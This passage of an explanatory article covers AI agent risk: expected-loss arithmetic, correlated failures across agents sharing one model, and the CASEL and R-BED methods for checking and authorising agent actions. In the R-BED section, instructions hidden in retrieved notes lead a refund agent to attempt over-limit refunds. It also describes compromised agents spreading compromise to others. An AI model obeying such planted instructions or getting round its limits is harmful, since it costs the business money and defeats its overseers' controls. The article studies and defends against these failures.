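Multiplying the separate averages gives an expected loss of $838 per episode, less than half the true mean of $1,775. Attacks are even more prominent in the worst 1% of episodes. They account for about 4,900 of those 5,000 episodes (98%), all of which a tester would miss by leaving attacks out.

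Nagaraj and Lee invented all the parameters in their simulation and built in the link between attacks and every factor. The simulation therefore illustrates the mistake but doesn't estimate how large it would be for real agents. The error is twofold in their simulation and eightfold with the shop's figures, which are also invented.

They also tested which kinds of attack would break a set of controls that worked in normal conditions. Some attacks that strengthened a single factor broke only one or two of the limits on losses. A coordinated campaign that raised all the factors moderately broke every limit, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.3. If an attack raises four factors of the working formula by only 50% each, expected harm rises about fivefold. A security team that looks only for a single major weakness could overlook such an attack.

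### Agents that share a model

Different agents' losses can also move together. Suppose 100 shops each run an agent with a 2% chance of losing $10,000 in a month. The expected total loss is 100 × 0.02 × $10,000, or $20,000 a month.

| | Independent failures | All fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected monthly loss | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Reserve that covers at least 99% of months | $60,000 | $1,000,000 |
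| Reserve per agent | $600 | $10,000 |

If the agents fail independently, the shops will rarely see more than six failures in one month. If all the agents run on one model and a faulty update breaks it, all 100 fail. Expected losses add up whether or not the failures are independent, so the mean total loss stays the same, but a good month at one shop no longer offsets a bad month at another.

In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, a single agent needs a reserve of $2,245 to cover 99% of cases. In a group of 256 agents, the reserve per agent falls to $153 if the agents fail independently and to $782 if they share a model. These figures cover only recoverable losses, which average $59, so they aren't comparable with the $1,775 above.

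Sharing a model takes away much of the benefit of a large group in this simulation, but far from all of it. The reserve of $782 for agents that share a model is 65% below what a single agent needs, compared with 93% below for independent agents. The paper describes agents that share a model as failing almost in unison and earning essentially no credit for diversification, which is stronger than these figures support.

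A limit on each agent's losses wouldn't show that agents are failing together. When Nagaraj and Lee raised the correlation between agents from 0.55 to 0.80, no single episode exceeded its limit, because the change affects only how many agents fail at once. They therefore want separate limits for single agents and for the whole group.

Nagaraj and Lee prove that even agents running different models can fail together if they defer to one another more under stress. A compromised agent may compromise others, which raises the mean as well. If each compromised agent compromises an average of 0.5 others, a single failure leads to two in total (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). If the average is more than one, the failure can spread to a large part of the group.

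### When a better system gets more work

A lower error rate can change how people use a system. Suppose an improved adviser halves its error rate to 1%, and the shop responds by tripling the number of requests to 30,000. Errors rise from 200 to 300 a month, and the expected loss rises from $800 to $1,200 if the other factors stay the same. Expected harm rises whenever exposure grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks.

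Some evidence suggests that people delegate more to systems they consider reliable. In the controlled simulations of *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants could hand over decisions about grammar, travel and images to an AI. Those who believed more strongly that the AI would be correct were much more likely to delegate. The effect was weakest for images, perhaps because people already delegated most of those decisions.

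*DoubleAgents* (2025) describes a study of an agent that helps organizers plan and send emails. Participants' comfort with letting it both draft and send emails rose from about 3 to 4.3 on a seven-point scale as they used it. One said they would intervene less once the system had proved consistent. Participants were less comfortable throughout with letting it send emails than with letting it monitor tasks, since mistakes in an email are more embarrassing.

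Neither study measured whether total harm rose after the real error rate fell. The first measured the effect of beliefs about accuracy, which may be wrong, and the second relied on what participants reported. They support the claim that delegation rises as errors fall, but not that it triples when errors halve.

People may also delegate less when the stakes are higher. In earlier research summarised in *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), trust correlated most strongly with people's willingness to delegate, but people strongly preferred not to give AI full control. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that users might adjust their use of AI to how safe it is, and that caution becomes more likely as failures become more serious.

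Exposure may fall again after a failure. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) models a manager who delegates a project to a cheap AI system and must decide when to return it to a more expensive person. Each incident makes further incidents more likely for a while, so it serves as a warning. The model is a mathematical hypothesis, not a finding about managers, but a harm forecast that holds N constant after a disastrous week is probably too high.

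Reliability can weaken checks too, which raises q. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) cites a study in which knowledge workers with more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) relates its findings on workplace agents to a 1983 warning that people stop practising the skills they would need if a reliable system failed. In the mathematical model of *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), AI improves the quality of work only if workers check it reliably enough. A worker who weighs only their own effort and rewards may sensibly delegate more than is good for the employer.

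A more extreme argument links greater reliability to greater severity. *AI Safety* (2024) describes a climber whose chalk improves her grip, which lets her climb higher, so she falls further when she falls. Similarly, if an AI system keeps growing more powerful and a safety measure only postpones its first failure, the measure makes that failure worse. The conclusion follows if failure is inevitable and always does more damage the later it happens, but not if the measure prevents the failure altogether or people use the extra time to limit what the system can do.

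### Where to spend the money

Halving any one factor halves expected harm if the others stay constant. The refund system that itself pays customers causes an expected loss of $96,000 a month, and halving any one factor would cut that to $48,000. The choice between improving the model and limiting its refunds therefore depends on what each costs.

| Change | Factor | Monthly cost | Saving if done alone | Saving if done in this order |
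|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit on each refund | severity, $300 to $150 | $2,000 | $48,000 | $48,000 |
| More checks on the payment server | take-effect probability, 80% to 40% | $5,000 | $48,000 | $24,000 |
| Daily audits | unrecovered share, 50% to 25% | $8,000 | $48,000 | $12,000 |
| Better model | error rate, 2% to 1% | $30,000 | $48,000 | $6,000 |

Each change alone would save more than it costs. But after the first three, only $12,000 of expected loss remains, so the better model would save just $6,000 and cost $30,000. A shop that approved all four based on separate estimates would expect to save $192,000 a month, twice the $96,000 it was losing.

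Halving the number of refunds would also halve the loss, but the shop would give up the benefits of the refunds it cut. In the previous section's example, each refund the system initiates is worth $2 to the shop, so cutting 20,000 of them would cost $40,000.

Further spending on one control also usually achieves less. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, the first increases in human review reduced the loss at the 99% level by $4,056 per unit of review, but increases near the reviewers' capacity reduced it by only $589 per unit. The shop should compare the next improvement it can buy for each factor, since halving a factor once may cost much less than halving it again.

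The simple rule fails when changing one factor changes another. With a reviewer like the one in Lijo's model, for example, halving p would double q, so the shop would save nothing on wrong refunds.

It also fails when an improvement reaches only the low-harm cases. In the example with attacks, eliminating every error in ordinary sessions would cut the error rate by 39% but expected harm by only 3%. Preventing half of the errors under attack would cut the error rate by 30% and expected harm by 48%. If the shop chose between suppliers by the fall in error rate, it would pick the product that prevents less harm.

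A change can also reduce the chance of an extreme loss without changing the formula's result. Suppose the 100 shops that share a model move half of their agents to a second model that fails independently, also 2% of the time. Their expected monthly loss is still $20,000, but the chance of losing the full $1,000,000 falls from 2% to 0.04%. They might pay for that even though it doesn't lower their average loss. Under the assumptions of Nagaraj and Lee's theorem on prevention, there may be no amount of review that keeps irreversible harm within a firm's limit.

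### CASEL: weighing each action

If the factors vary between actions, a system can estimate them before carrying out each one. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a program that sits between an AI agent and its tools and decides how closely to check each proposed action.

For each action, CASEL estimates the probability and consequence of failure on a scale from 0 to 1. The consequence starts from a fixed severity for the tool and rises or falls with the scope of the action, such as the number of records or the amount of money. CASEL also puts the action into one of four reversibility classes, which determine what checks are possible. For example, it can test a reversible change on a separate copy, but it can't do this with an irreversible payment.

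It then calculates a cost for each option:

**cost = remaining share × failure probability × consequence + cost of computing + cost of interrupting a person.**

The remaining share is the fraction of failures the check would miss. CASEL chooses the option with the lowest cost. If the request is too ambiguous, it first asks the user to clarify, because checking can't recover an intention the user never stated.

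Suppose the refund system has a 20% chance of being wrong about each of the following actions. The table uses Zhang and colleagues' standard settings, in which an automated check misses 42% of failures, a trial on a copy misses 15%, and human approval misses 4%.

| Action | Consequence | Run directly | Automated check | Stronger check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | 0.05 | **0.010** | 0.024 | not available |
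| Change a price | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.062 | **0.048** (trial on a copy) |
| Send an irreversible payment | 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.096 | **0.061** (human approval) |

A system that looked only at the failure probability would treat all three alike.

This method multiplies the two estimates for each action, then adds up the products to get the expected harm of the job. This avoids the mistake of multiplying averages.

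Zhang and colleagues tested CASEL in a simulation that used random numbers in place of a real agent. They ran it 20 times, each with 6,000 jobs of 20 actions. Of these actions, 58% only read information, 28% were reversible and 14% were irreversible. They compared several rules for choosing what to check, all using the same types of check and the same amount of computation. The first row shows the results without any checks.

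| Rule | Jobs with a severe failure | Average harm per job | Actions needing human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.8% | 0.428 | 0% |
| Failure probability | 14.8% | 0.184 | 6.9% |
| Consequence | 4.4% | 0.136 | 13.8% |
| Failure probability × consequence | 5.8% | 0.120 | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.0% | 0.123 | 8.7% |

CASEL halved severe failures compared with ranking by failure probability alone. But a much simpler rule, which gives the strongest available check to the actions with the highest products, did slightly better on both measures of harm. CASEL does require about 30% fewer human approvals, which could matter a great deal to the shop if its clerk is already busy.

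When Zhang and colleagues allowed CASEL only automated checks, severe failures rose to 15.5%. They conclude that matching the check to the action's reversibility accounts for most of the gain. The result also depends heavily on their assumptions, because this version lost the two checks they had assumed to be most effective.

Giving each job a risk budget raised severe failures to 11.8%. Once a job had used up its budget, CASEL checked even low-risk actions, which left less computing time for checking dangerous actions elsewhere. This result isn't evidence against a hard cap on the money a system can pay out in a day, because such a cap limits the loss directly.

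Bad estimates did more damage. When CASEL's estimates of failure probability were half what they should have been, the rate of severe failures rose from 7.0% to 16.6%. Halving the estimated consequences raised the rate to 18.8%. Halving every estimate leaves the order of the actions unchanged but makes each check look half as valuable, so CASEL runs more actions directly. CASEL still did better than ranking by failure probability at the same cost. When the checks were half as effective, the rate rose to 21.0%.

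These tests made every estimate wrong by the same factor. A capable attacker would try to make a dangerous action look safe while leaving the other estimates alone, which could change the order as well. The consequence scale is also a weak point because it stops at 1. If the shop assigns 1 to a loss of $10,000, CASEL will treat a loss of $10 million as no worse.

An operator can also set a limit on the average loss from actions that run without a check and require statistical evidence that CASEL meets it. In the simulation, 40,000 past actions weren't enough evidence to certify a limit below 0.014, although the true average was under 0.005. Few operators would have that many records, each with a reliable judgment of whether the action was wrong and how much harm it did.

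Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed rather than measured how effective the checks are, so the results only rank the rules within their simulation. They plan tests with real agents but have not run them.

### R-BED: rules for authorisation

CASEL will run even a very dangerous action unchecked if the estimated chance of failure is low enough. With its standard settings, an irreversible action with the highest possible consequence gets no check when that estimate is below about 3.4%. Out of 1,000 such actions with a 3% chance of failure, about 30 would go wrong.

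Srivastava doesn't allow this kind of trade in *R-BED*. He uses the expected-loss formula for single types of failure but refuses to combine a system's risks into one score, and he holds that a small expected value never makes a prohibited or irreversible harm acceptable. The method is for deciding whether a whole system may operate, and under what conditions.

Evaluators first write down specific claims about the system. They mark each as supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable, and record who produced the evidence and when it expires. Eight rules then restrict what the person in charge may authorise. For example, nobody may fully deploy a system while a claim linked to severe or irreversible harm is unresolved. A safeguard counts only if there is evidence that it works, and nobody may record the remaining risk as zero just because no failure has occurred. The possible decisions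 are to deploy the system, restrict it, refer the decision to a higher authority, fix a fault and retest, or stop.

Srivastava illustrates the rules with his invented refund agent. In one test, evaluators hide instructions in notes that the agent retrieves, and in 3 of 20 cases it attempts a refund above its limit. The existing safeguard blocks all 25 over-limit refunds that the evaluators try to force through. But 25 blocked refunds are consistent with a failure rate as high as 13.7%, and the evaluators had set the maximum at 10%, so the claim that the safeguard works is unresolved. They add an independent check on the server and then run the 60 attempts described earlier.

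| Claim | Evidence after the repair | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden notes cannot override the refund policy | 3 of 20 caused an over-limit attempt | refuted, but the server now blocks the attempts |
| The server blocks refunds above the limit | 0 of 60 attempts succeeded | supported for the tested version |
| No unauthorised refund ever goes through | no evidence from realistic operation | unresolved |

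A manager who entered the observed zero for q would calculate an expected harm of zero and deploy the agent. Under R-BED, the unresolved prohibition rules out deployment, and the agent instead gets a 30-day pilot on 5% of requests, with human approval. The 5% share limits only the scale of a failure, so the pilot also depends on the server's checks.

The method also deals with factors that change together by requiring evaluators to list the components each piece of evidence depends on. In the example, a small change to the prompt affects no evidence, but a major change of model invalidates the result on over-limit refunds and returns that claim to unresolved. This is odd, because the claim is that the server blocks such refunds regardless of what the model does. Srivastava says the dependencies are illustrative assumptions. A team would waste time on retests if it listed too many dependencies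 and would rely on outdated evidence if it listed too few.

The shop can use R-BED to determine that its system isn't ready. But because R-BED doesn't produce a combined score, the shop can't use it to determine whether a $5,000 check or an $8,000 audit would prevent more harm. R-BED ranks how much attention different risks need by applying a fixed series of rules about severity, exposure and the quality of the evidence, without multiplying ordinal scores. The shop could use these rules to decide which actions to forbid, then multiply probability by consequence to decide which of the remaining actions to check.

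No one has yet shown that R-BED leads to better decisions. Srivastava calls its thresholds and review schedules illustrative. He has proposed studies to test seven hypotheses, but nobody has carried them out. One hypothesis is that R-BED's rules block unjustified deployments without also blocking many justified ones. Another is that monitoring failures according to their consequences prevents more harm than monitoring the most frequent ones.
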